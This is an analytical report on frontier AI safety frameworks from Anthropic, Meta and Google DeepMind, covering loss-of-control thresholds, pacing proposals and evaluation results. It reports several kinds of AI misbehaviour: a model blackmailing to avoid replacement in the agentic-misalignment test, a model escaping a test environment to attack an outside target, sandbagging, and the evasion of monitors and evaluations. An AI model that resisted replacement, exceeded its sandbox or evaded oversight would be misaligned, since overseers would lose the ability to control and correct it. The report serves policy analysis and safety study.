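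The old policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will argue for the recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For misalignment, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee that it will, because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

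An appendix sets out what Anthropic still promises to do in three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as it needs to, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
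| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic had in mind when it dropped the old promise. Amodei describes something like this as normal, since leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The first commitment would not apply because Anthropic would have no clear lead. Nor would the second, because one careless competitor would cancel it. Anthropic would then decide whether to pause. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated explicitly that the company may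 pause in other circumstances, and in it Anthropic promises to "strongly consider" doing so.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one a massive change. The critic argued that if the promise had always depended on other companies, Anthropic could have written that into the policy from the start. Anthropic can fairly answer that a promise it no longer expects to keep would mislead people. The old promise was useful, though, because an employee or a journalist could check whether the safeguards were ready and whether the company had stopped. Under the new policy, they would also need to know how far ahead Anthropic was and how safe its competitors were, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information itself.

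The rewrite did add some checks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally make the final decision. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees Anthropic's mission, must both approve. Anthropic must also have an outsider review any heavily redacted report on a "highly capable" model.

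### When a model counts as highly capable

A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and the trend points to further acceleration.

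Doubling the speed means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, so "effective" computing grows ninefold. At double speed, it would grow 81-fold, because the ninefold increase would happen twice in a year. Doubling the speed is a stricter test than doubling researchers' productivity, which does not necessarily double the pace.

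Version 3.4 narrowed the threshold further. The threshold would not be met if AI's help only kept progress at its usual pace when it would otherwise have slowed to half that. Anthropic reasons that the causes of the slowdown might keep cancelling out AI's help, so there would be no runaway acceleration. It also admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". Two of the policy's four revisions between April and July changed the threshold.

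METR's November finding shows why the exact wording of Anthropic's threshold matters. METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up, but the true figure could be above or below double. The threshold also concerns overall capabilities, not just the well-specified tasks METR's measure favoured, and the baseline is the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed significantly. Anthropic could reasonably conclude that it had not crossed the threshold, and an outside reviewer could reasonably disagree.

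### Testing the argument from competition

A simple calculation shows when the argument from competition works. Suppose a careful developer's system would carry a 1% risk of catastrophe and its rival's would carry 3%. Whoever finishes first determines what happens, and each is equally likely to be first. These figures are assumptions. If x is the chance that the rival finishes first, a is the careful developer's risk and b is the rival's, then

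total risk = (1 − x) × a + x × b

| | Careful developer's risk | Rival's risk | Chance the rival is first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 1% | 3% | 50% | 2% |
| The careful developer pauses, and the rival changes nothing | 0.5% | 3% | 90% | 2.75% |
| The careful developer pauses, and the rival also becomes more careful | 0.5% | 1% | 90% | 0.95% |

If the rival changes nothing, the pause halves the risk from the careful developer's system but still makes the world more dangerous. If the rival follows, the pause cuts the total risk by more than half. The total falls below 2% once the rival's risk drops below about 2.2%, so the rival need not become as careful as in the last row. Assuming the rival either follows or changes nothing, pausing is better if the chance of it following is above about 42%.

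Short pauses are easier to justify. If a pause halved the careful developer's risk but raised the rival's chance of finishing first to only 55%, the total risk would be about 1.9%, even if the rival changed nothing. The pause would stop being worthwhile if the rival's chance reached 60%.

The calculation also assumes that only the first system matters, which would be true if its developer could use it to prevent a later system from causing a catastrophe. If both systems eventually go into use and either could independently cause a catastrophe, their order makes no difference. The total risk would then be about 4.0% without the pause and 3.5% with it, so the careful developer should pause whatever its rival does.

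Each developer also has to decide whether it is the careful one, and if two developers both believe they are, both will refuse to pause for the same reason. Anthropic's policy acknowledges a version of this problem, which is that one developer's idea of good safeguards may differ greatly from another's. It suggests that third parties judge every developer's safety arguments, ideally under government rules.

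Companies sometimes follow one another. OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators soon after Anthropic did, and GovAI notes that frontier safety frameworks also became a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU. These examples suggest that it is too pessimistic to assume rivals would do nothing in response to a pause, though they do not show that a rival would give up months of training, a much bigger sacrifice than publishing a document. A visible pause might be one of the few ways to find out whether one would.

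### Low, and no longer very low

In its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic must rate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. It rates misalignment "in high-stakes settings", where people rely heavily on AI systems with access to sensitive assets. The main concern for now is sabotage inside AI companies. A model might tamper with the training of its successor, or with the evidence that its successor is safe, and so raise the chance of a catastrophe later.

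Anthropic published its latest Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low". It also disclosed a model called Model 2, which it has no plans to release. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong explanation of the report, notes that Anthropic analysed misalignment more formally than automated research or chemical and biological weapons.

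The earlier documents show what evidence goes into such ratings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) started with reasons to expect little sabotage, such as experience with earlier models and the difficulty of producing a research model that is coherently or subtly misaligned. It then used pre-release tests, in which Anthropic found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and only limited misalignment in particular contexts. Neither kind of evidence is conclusive, because a new model may differ from earlier ones and may recognise that it is being tested.

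Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) also covers the training process. Anthropic examined the training environments and data, tried to defeat its own monitoring, and considered whether training had contaminated the tests, which could make a model look better aligned than it was. It also examined abilities a model would need for sabotage, including reasoning in ways people cannot read, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively. A low risk rating can therefore rest on a model's good behaviour, on its inability to get away with bad behaviour, or on both. As models become more capable, that inability becomes a weaker reason for a low rating, and more depends on good behaviour, which is harder to establish.

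Something similar is happening with automated research. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a cybersecurity blogger, Anthropic rated that risk low in August but with noticeably less conviction, because models had become too capable for its best tests. Anthropic's February report had put the risk at "very low". METR, whose reviewers had some non-public information, had already concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the February report did not adequately support that rating, and had "a number of significant issues" with its analytical rigour. The rating may still be correct, but the public would have to trust Anthropic's judgement.

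The August report also shows that Anthropic can be wrong about its own safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors, and nobody noticed for eleven months. This failure created a risk of misuse and does not show that any model was misaligned, but a misalignment rating also depends on Anthropic's monitoring working as intended. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the reports, calls some of the disclosures alarming but gives the company credit for making them. He says he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and would not have expected Anthropic to reveal them all.

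### We Must Pace the Frontier

By September Amodei no longer thought that better safeguards alone were enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must improve their models more slowly. His first reason is that AI has been helping to build its successors and has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. His second is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be far above Apollo's boundary for loss of control. He adds that Anthropic has had similar but less severe incidents.

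His plan has three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Developers give independent evaluators, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check training as well as finished models and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where such agreements might be illegal.
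3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, in ways that allow both sides to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei compares this step to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. As quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants companies to start setting voluntary standards without waiting for new laws. He also wants tighter chip export controls so that China does not overtake the United States during a slowdown.

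Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then could not act coherently on their own, so he compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Researchers can see what goes wrong in today's models. He thinks even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spend them on alignment. This answers the objection that a pause achieves nothing, but it means that a slowdown without more safety work would mostly postpone the danger.

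The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, but governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Without government help, the second step is legally difficult and the third is impossible.

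### Six weeks and fourteen days

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for US legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the last principle would block a developer from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Before 2026, Anthropic had promised to do something close to this on its own. A law would bind its US rivals too, which would answer much of the argument from competition.

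Anthropic had also taken several steps without waiting for a law:

- It moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by then.
- For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on more capable ones.
- It pushed back the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

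The first of these is the clearest case of Anthropic giving up time in the race. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says Anthropic decided it needed better alignment and security for the next generation of models than it had at the time. No incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) reports that the company used the time to move technical staff to safety work and to build computing systems that better protect model weights from theft. A delay like this is easier to defend against the argument from competition than a long pause, because six weeks might not change who finishes first. But it still has to improve safety enough to outweigh any added chance that a rival finishes first. In the worked example, a pause that lowered the careful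 developer's risk from 1% to just 0.9% would be worthwhile only if the rival's chance of finishing first stayed below about 52%.

Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* describes the 14-day wait as a limit on full recursive self-improvement. The wait's effect depends on how often Anthropic finishes a new model. METR learned of three finished between July and October, about one every six weeks. If each had advanced the frontier, the newest model would have been unavailable for this research about a third of the time. Research would have slowed by much less than a third, since staff could still use the previous model. The wait at least gives Anthropic time to look for problems in a model before using it to help develop the next one.

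None of this amounts to a general pause, which Amodei still considers "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not get powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. If Anthropic no longer believed safe AI was possible, he writes, "we would stop". He does not name a test result or level of risk that would change his mind. Anthropic may become more specific soon, as its roadmap of 19 October includes a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

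### Critics inside and outside the company

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned shortly before Amodei's September essay and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. Giving up money suggests he was sincere, though it is not evidence about the size of the risk. Alberto credits his resignation with bringing worries about AI safety into the mainstream, which helped Amodei's proposal find an audience.

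Some critics doubt the company's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that in June Anthropic called for developers to slow down or temporarily pause, days after it had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing. A company that asks everyone to slow down while it is among the leaders may be trying to protect its position. The listing took place on 19 November and raised $81 billion. Anthropic delayed its next model after that, when it also had shareholders to answer to, which is harder to explain as marketing. The share price rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, so investors did not punish the company for it, at least at first.

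Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's whole strategy. Amodei calls it a "race to the top", in which a leading developer shows that responsible practices are possible and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which makes others race too. The worked example omits this effect by treating the rival's 3% as fixed. If Anthropic's progress pushes the rival to hurry, Anthropic is responsible for some of that 3%, and a pause would lower it. Amodei acknowledges that leading gives Anthropic more influence but also accelerates the field. He says the company has at times given up revenue or part of its lead to stay true to its mission.

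Mowshowitz also says Amodei does not explain in the essay why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would discover that it cannot. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. The answer would show how much Anthropic's position depends on competition, because if Amodei would reject even that pause, he must think the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

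Embedded evaluators could help settle some of these disputes, but Mowshowitz reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full employee-like access each company promised. Developers want to protect trade secrets even when they have no misconduct to hide. He also worries that a careless company could write a risk report that satisfies the law but reveals little. Anthropic has both a compliance framework for California's law and its Responsible Scaling Policy.

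## Meta: loss of control as a risk threshold

OpenAI and Anthropic largely tie their strictest promises to automated AI research, while Meta, which makes the Muse models, treats loss of control as a danger in its own right. It has done so since version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026. The first version, from February 2025, covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In version 2, Meta also removed the word "Stop" from its rule for the most dangerous models.

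### The definition and the four criteria

Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could significantly affect the world, and "cannot feasibly regain" that ability. The word "feasibly" makes this definition similar to the Safety Report's 2026 wording, which includes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* adds three reasons why recovery might be infeasible: the AI might resist, regaining control might cost too much or need more coordination than people can manage, or nobody might understand what the AI is doing.

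An outcome has to meet four criteria before Meta sets thresholds for it.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace a causal path to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it |
| Catastrophic | The harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible |
| Net new | Existing tools without general-purpose AI could not produce it at the same scale or cost |
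| Instantaneous or irremediable | People would feel the effects at once, or would have no feasible way to repair them |

Meta relies on its other safety processes for harms that unfold gradually or can be partly repaired. A slow decline that nobody could reverse might still meet the last criterion, but it would more likely fail the plausibility test, because decades of growing dependence on AI are hard to simulate in a laboratory. Meta lists the erosion of human oversight through dependence and lost skills only as an "emerging" concern, without a threshold.

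### Why Meta tracks failed oversight

Meta does not list the disasters that an uncontrolled AI might cause. It tracks two failures that could come before them.

| What Meta could lose | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| The ability to evaluate a model's safety before release | New abilities appear faster than staff can test for them, or models behave differently in tests than in use |
| The ability to monitor a model in operation | The AI disables or corrupts its monitors, or adapts its behaviour so that they miss what it is doing |

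Meta gives two reasons for using loss of control as a risk threshold. Its researchers found that many routes to catastrophe involve the same few failures, and they think it is impossible to foresee many of the final harms or their timing.

Neither failure is itself a catastrophe, so Meta needs a further step to meet its own criteria. It assumes in a footnote that catastrophic harm "would eventually materialize" once an AI system stopped performing as intended, and that nobody can realistically expect such a system to perform as intended forever. Stix and colleagues reason similarly about their state of vulnerability, in which a small yearly risk becomes a large one over decades.

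The assumption is reasonable if the loss is permanent. But if monitoring fails on Monday and engineers restore it on Thursday, an illustrative 1% yearly risk of catastrophe amounts to about 0.008% over those three days. Meta's definition requires that people cannot feasibly regain control, but the two failures it tracks can be reversible. For example, a company could lose its monitoring and still be able to switch the model off. Meta therefore mostly measures loss of oversight, so its thresholds are useful as early warnings but are weak evidence that control has been lost.

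Meta has set thresholds for the risks where its tests are most mature, which are not necessarily the greatest dangers. It puts failures of containment among its emerging concerns, including models that copy out their own weights or acquire money and computing power. Yet the best-known incidents of 2026 began with agents getting out of test environments. In one, Meta's own Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a cyber test and compromised an outside target, according to a letter from US senator Blunt Rochester (2026). In October, according to Forlini's *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* (2026), Anthropic warned that AI models could start to replicate themselves "within months".

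Meta considers loss of control about as likely with a model that only its own staff use as with one it has released. It plans to assess internal use regularly and give summaries to the authorities where appropriate. The scheme is harder to apply to models whose weights Meta publishes, because Meta cannot monitor a model that other people run on their own computers.

### One model, two stages

Suppose Meta has just trained a new model. The thresholds below are Meta's, and the model's results are invented.

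The assessment starts with a capability checkpoint, which consists of fairly simple tests of three abilities:

- completing software tasks, consistently and without help, that would take an experienced person two hours or more
- doing markedly worse on chosen tests when prompted to, while performing normally on others
- carrying out a main task and a conflicting side task together, with little loss of quality on the main one

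A model with none of these abilities is rated "moderate or lower" and needs no specific safeguards. A model with at least one moves to the second stage. The imagined model completes 80% of the two-hour tasks, so it moves to that stage.

In the second stage, Meta tests whether the model can do the work of a senior research engineer who improves AI at Meta. It also tests whether the model can recognise an evaluation and adjust its behaviour without getting caught, and whether it can identify monitoring systems and get past them. If Meta's evaluators cannot rule out with reasonable confidence that the model is capable of evasion, they treat it as capable.

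The imagined model completes only a third of the research tasks, and the monitors catch nearly all of its attempts at evasion, but it can still cross the threshold if it makes AI progress much faster than in the past. Meta measures this by how quickly models saturate new benchmarks, meaning they score too high for the test to distinguish good models from better ones. In each of several fields, such as mathematics and agentic tasks, models must saturate at least two of the latest benchmarks, released within an 18-month period, no more than six months after each comes out.

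Suppose researchers publish one mathematics benchmark in January and another in October, and models master them in five and four months. Two benchmarks for agents follow the same pattern. Meta could then conclude in February, 13 months after the first release, that progress had accelerated. That is late for a warning about a process that might finish within a year. The rule also depends on how hard people make the benchmarks, and it cannot distinguish progress due to AI researchers from progress due to more chips. Its advantage over OpenAI's fivefold speed-up and Anthropic's doubling is that outsiders can look up when a public benchmark appeared and when a model mastered it.

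Meta also examines how the model tends to behave. Meta looks for a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of agentic misalignment. The hypothetical model passes both, with scores of 62% and 30%. Meta calls these limits illustrative and weighs them together with the other results.

Because of the benchmark result, staff carry out more threat modelling and write safety cases to decide which of the two upper levels applies.

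| Level | When it applies | What Meta may do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to any of the scenarios | Deploy it |
| High | Deployment could substantially contribute to one | Deploy it once safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Continued development could substantially contribute to one, or deployment could uniquely enable one and safeguards would not be enough in the planned setting | Deploy it on the same condition as at the high level, and develop it further only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |

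If the imagined model speeds up research inside Meta before anyone releases it, the danger arises during development, and critical is the natural rating.

### What the tests of honesty and misalignment measure

MASK measures whether a model lies under pressure. Testers first ask neutral questions to find out what the model believes. They then give it a reason to say something else, for instance by having it write for a company with something to hide, and compare the two answers. The test measures honesty separately from knowledge, so a model that is sincerely mistaken does not count as lying.

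In the agentic misalignment test, which Anthropic researchers published in 2025, a model works as an agent at a fictional company. It might learn from company emails that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. The test measures how often the model takes a harmful action, such as blackmail. Because the scenarios are contrived, a high score shows a tendency under unusual pressure more than it predicts everyday behaviour.

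Meta ran both tests on Muse Spark, the first model from its new AI laboratory, and on three rivals.

| Model | MASK honesty rate (at least 40%) | Harmful actions in agentic misalignment (at most 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 89.1% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1% | 51.4% |

Both limits are loose. A model could meet them while being dishonest in 60% of the MASK cases and acting harmfully in half of the agentic misalignment cases. Two rival models scored zero on agentic misalignment, so a much stricter limit was achievable, although some models may do well partly because they recognise a well-known public test.

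Muse Spark's 47.7% is also uncomfortably close to the 50% limit. If Meta had run the scenarios 500 times, the margin of error would be about ±4.4 percentage points, so the true rate could be above the limit. Meta dated the framework 7 April and unveiled Muse Spark the next day (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). No public evidence shows that Meta chose the limit to fit the result, but a limit is more credible if the company publishes it before anyone could know the score.

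Muse Spark did not strictly have to meet either limit. The limits apply once a model reaches the checkpoint for two-hour software tasks or the one for hidden side tasks, and according to Meta, Muse Spark had reached neither.

### Is two hours still a useful line?

Meta gave Muse Spark an easier software test than the one in its framework. It used problems that need more than an hour of human work from SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real programming tasks. The model solved 42.9%, just short of the roughly 50% that Meta regards as a sign of the engineering skill needed to automate AI research.

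Muse Spark did worse in machine learning competitions, where it earned a medal in 15.8% of attempts, far below Meta's threshold of 60%. It had 24 hours for each task but usually stopped after about four. GPT-5.4 earned medals in 18.6% of attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 40.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 52%, though Meta suspects that the last two had memorized winning solutions. In a third test, based on 20 problems from research papers, Muse Spark beat the best published human result on five, but on two of those it did so in fewer than half of its attempts.

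Frontier models have since progressed well beyond two-hour tasks. Christiano cites a 40% success rate on ten-hour freelance jobs. That is not consistent performance, but a model that achieves it should complete most two-hour jobs, although complex debugging remains an exception.

Almost every leading model should now reach the second stage. This is acceptable because a screening test should let through too many models rather than too few. But the decision then depends on the second stage, and Meta describes the threat modelling behind that stage's tests of evasion and monitoring as nascent.

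### From "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations"

In the 2025 version, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Meta promised that if a model reached the critical level and nothing could mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". Version 2 does not include those words. According to its change log, Meta changed the measure at the critical level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the measure at the high level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

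There is a good case that the new rule is simply more workable. The old promise was also conditional, and "stop unless the model can be made safe" forbids the same things as "continue only if the model can be made safe". In version 2, Meta still says it would continue only after finishing its risk assessments and showing that safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. A literal stop to development could even do harm, because it would prevent Meta from retraining a model to make it more honest.

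Meta also broadened the test for crossing a threshold. The old thresholds applied to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that it was essential. The main standard is now whether the model would "substantially contribute", meaning that it was a material factor. Suppose that a model and a large supply of new chips together cause capabilities to advance faster than Meta's evaluators can assess them. The model is a material factor in that failure but not essential to it, so it could cross the new threshold but not the old one. Meta described the revised framework as "more rigorous" when announcing it, which is fair on this point.

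The promise may be weaker, partly because its wording is inconsistent. The table of thresholds allows development if risks are "within acceptable levels", without defining them, while the explanation that follows requires moderate or lower risk. A company under pressure could choose the vaguer standard. At the critical level, Meta also limits its extra protection of model weights to what is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the level and decide on deployment, and no outsider has to agree.

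Meta says the tight limits on access needed at the critical level would be "functionally incompatible with continued active development", so development of a critical model would probably stop for a while anyway. Deleting the word seems to have gained Meta little except more freedom to decide when development can resume.

The new rule seems workable for biological weapons, because testers can pose as attackers and check whether a filter holds. But a model that is critical for loss of control may be one that Meta can no longer evaluate or monitor reliably, which it would need to do to show that a safeguard works. The old rule was clearer in that case, since a company that cannot trust its tests can still stop. Keeping "Stop" for loss of control alone, with an outside body to confirm when work may resume, would have answered most of the practical objections and kept the rule clear.

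### What Meta concluded about its Muse models

Meta has not publicly rated any Muse model above "moderate or lower" for loss of control. Its report on Muse Spark is dated 28 April, almost three weeks after the model's debut. Meta rated the model's loss of control risk moderate or lower even before safeguards, because the model lacked the combination of abilities and tendencies that loss of control would require. Meta could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone make biological or chemical weapons, so it rated that risk high before safeguards and moderate or lower after them.

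Despite its rating, Muse Spark could do badly on selected dangerous-capability tests when Meta told it to, which looks like one of the three checkpoint abilities. The rating stayed down because a simple monitor caught this behaviour more than 90% of the time, with false alarms in under 5% of cases. The model also struggled to pursue a hidden goal without doing worse at its main task.

Apollo Research, which tested Muse Spark independently, found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. In Meta's own tests, 19.8% of the model's samples from public benchmarks included a suspicion that it was being tested, compared with 2% of those from internal ones. Meta found effects on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. It acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole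 evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out. The internal results are reassuring about Muse Spark, whose other abilities were modest, but would be less so for a stronger model that was equally good at spotting tests.

Later models kept the same rating for loss of control. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version that coordinates several agents on one problem, which Meta concluded did not change any threshold. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, dated 9 July 2026, Meta could no longer rule out a high risk from cyberattacks either, before safeguards, but it still rated loss of control as moderate or lower. Less than a month later, Meta disclosed that this model had broken out of a test. The incident does not formally conflict with the rating, but this reflects the framework's lack of a containment threshold more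 than the model's safety.

In October, Meta released Muse Wonder. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model card covers loss of control and rates the remaining risk as moderate or lower with protections in place, and that Meta has promised a full safety report. That rating does not show how dangerous the model would be without the protections. This matters more for Muse Wonder than for Muse Spark. By Meta's own benchmarks, which Forlini cites, the new models outperform GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 in areas including coding, so weak engineering skills can hardly be the main reason for a low rating any more.

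### Why Meta delayed Muse

On 15 September, three days after Amodei's call to pace the frontier, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta had held back Muse for "several months" to work on safety and security, according to Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar* (2026). Muse here is a personal agent that shops, books travel, sends emails and makes payments for its users. The delay therefore concerned a product, and Zuckerberg did not say that a model had crossed one of the framework's thresholds or that Meta had paused any training.

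Reports from inside the company complicate his account. Engineers discovered several vulnerabilities in the weeks before the September launch. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026, 404 Media) reports that one could have let a user reach sensitive internal databases. Each user's Muse runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that should be isolated from Meta's own systems, and the flaws offered a way out of it. UNN's summary of the same reporting, *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta’s Muse AI agent before launch*, says that teams worked nights and weekends, and that a source at Meta believed they had to finish without moving the launch date. The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* says that an outside researcher later found another serious flaw that could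 have exposed users' emails and files.

Both accounts can be true, since Meta may have postponed the launch by months and then refused to postpone it again. The known flaws mainly gave human attackers a way in, so they were more a security problem than a loss of control, though an agent that found one could use it too.

### Zuckerberg's case against a coordinated slowdown

Zuckerberg cites Meta's delay of the Muse AI launch as evidence that companies do not need to slow down together. He wrote that every laboratory has both a duty and an incentive to go only as fast as safe training allows. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he reasons that people will abandon agents that do not do what they ask, and that a company whose AI causes harm faces serious legal and financial consequences. He also favours a wide network of outside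 evaluators and wants companies to devote most of their computing power to serving people instead of racing toward AI that improves itself.

The argument from incentives works for failures that customers notice. A shopping agent that buys the wrong things will lose users within weeks. The argument is weaker for a model that only the company's own researchers use, because no customer sees how that model behaves. Liability is also limited because a company cannot pay more than it is worth, so the threat of damages deters a billion-dollar accident much better than one that would bankrupt the company many times over.

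His proposal on computing power would address automated research directly, but it is a promise about how that power is divided, not about how much goes to research. Meta plans $145 billion in capital spending on computing in 2026, according to Forlini. If nine-tenths of that served users, the remaining $14.5 billion would still be enough for a very large research programme.

Zuckerberg again rejected a coordinated slowdown in an October interview with the Financial Times. Forlini calls this a "weakest link" problem, in which one company that refuses to slow down can undo the restraint of the others. This argument, like Anthropic's argument from competition, is strongest if the first system to arrive decides the outcome. Since Muse Wonder, Meta has been close enough to the front to win such a race.

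## Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ranks loss of control lower than Meta does. A model that might undermine human control reaches only the laboratory's threshold for "significant" harm. A model reaches a threshold for severe harm through AI research only if it accelerates that research or takes it over. Microsoft's AI chief has promised to stop work on any system that might escape control, but he said this in an interview. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set its limit as a score on a test of honesty, which anyone can measure.

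### How Google DeepMind's rule took shape

Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times. At the end of July 2026, its *Frontier safety* page listed version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, as the newest.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had only an exploratory warning level for models that start to reason deceptively. In version 3.0, published in September 2025, the company addressed misaligned models that might interfere with operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down" them (Google DeepMind, 2025). The EU Code uses the same three verbs. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) treated this as the main news in the update. But the new levels were only illustrative, and the company attached no rule for deciding when the risk was acceptable.

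Version 3.1 has such a rule. That version attracted less notice, perhaps because it was the only one published without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis.

### The levels for undermining control

In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the level closest to loss of control combines situational awareness, the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which the model runs, with stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the level when it has enough of both that, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This wording is fairly cautious because Google does not have to show that the model could do this.

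This is a "tracked" level, which covers significant but not severe harm. Two "critical" levels concern AI research.

| Level | What the model can do | Security Google recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | Possibly undermine human control if it has no extra safeguards | An adequate level, not specified |
| Research acceleration (critical) | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Level 3 |
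| Research automation (critical) | Fully do the work of "any team" at Google that improves AI, at about the same cost | Level 4 |

The security levels come from a RAND scale for protecting model weights, where higher levels protect against stronger attackers. Level 3 may include measures that stop any one person from accessing the weights alone, and level 4 may also include isolating the weights. Google notes that such security also protects against a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems.

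Google's research levels are less precise than those of its competitors. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a fivefold speed-up and Anthropic's requires a doubling, while Google gives no figure for "substantially". "Any team" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a single team or all of them. Google's cost condition is harder to meet than Anthropic's. AI that could do the work of every research team for three times what the staff cost would cross Anthropic's threshold but not Google's.

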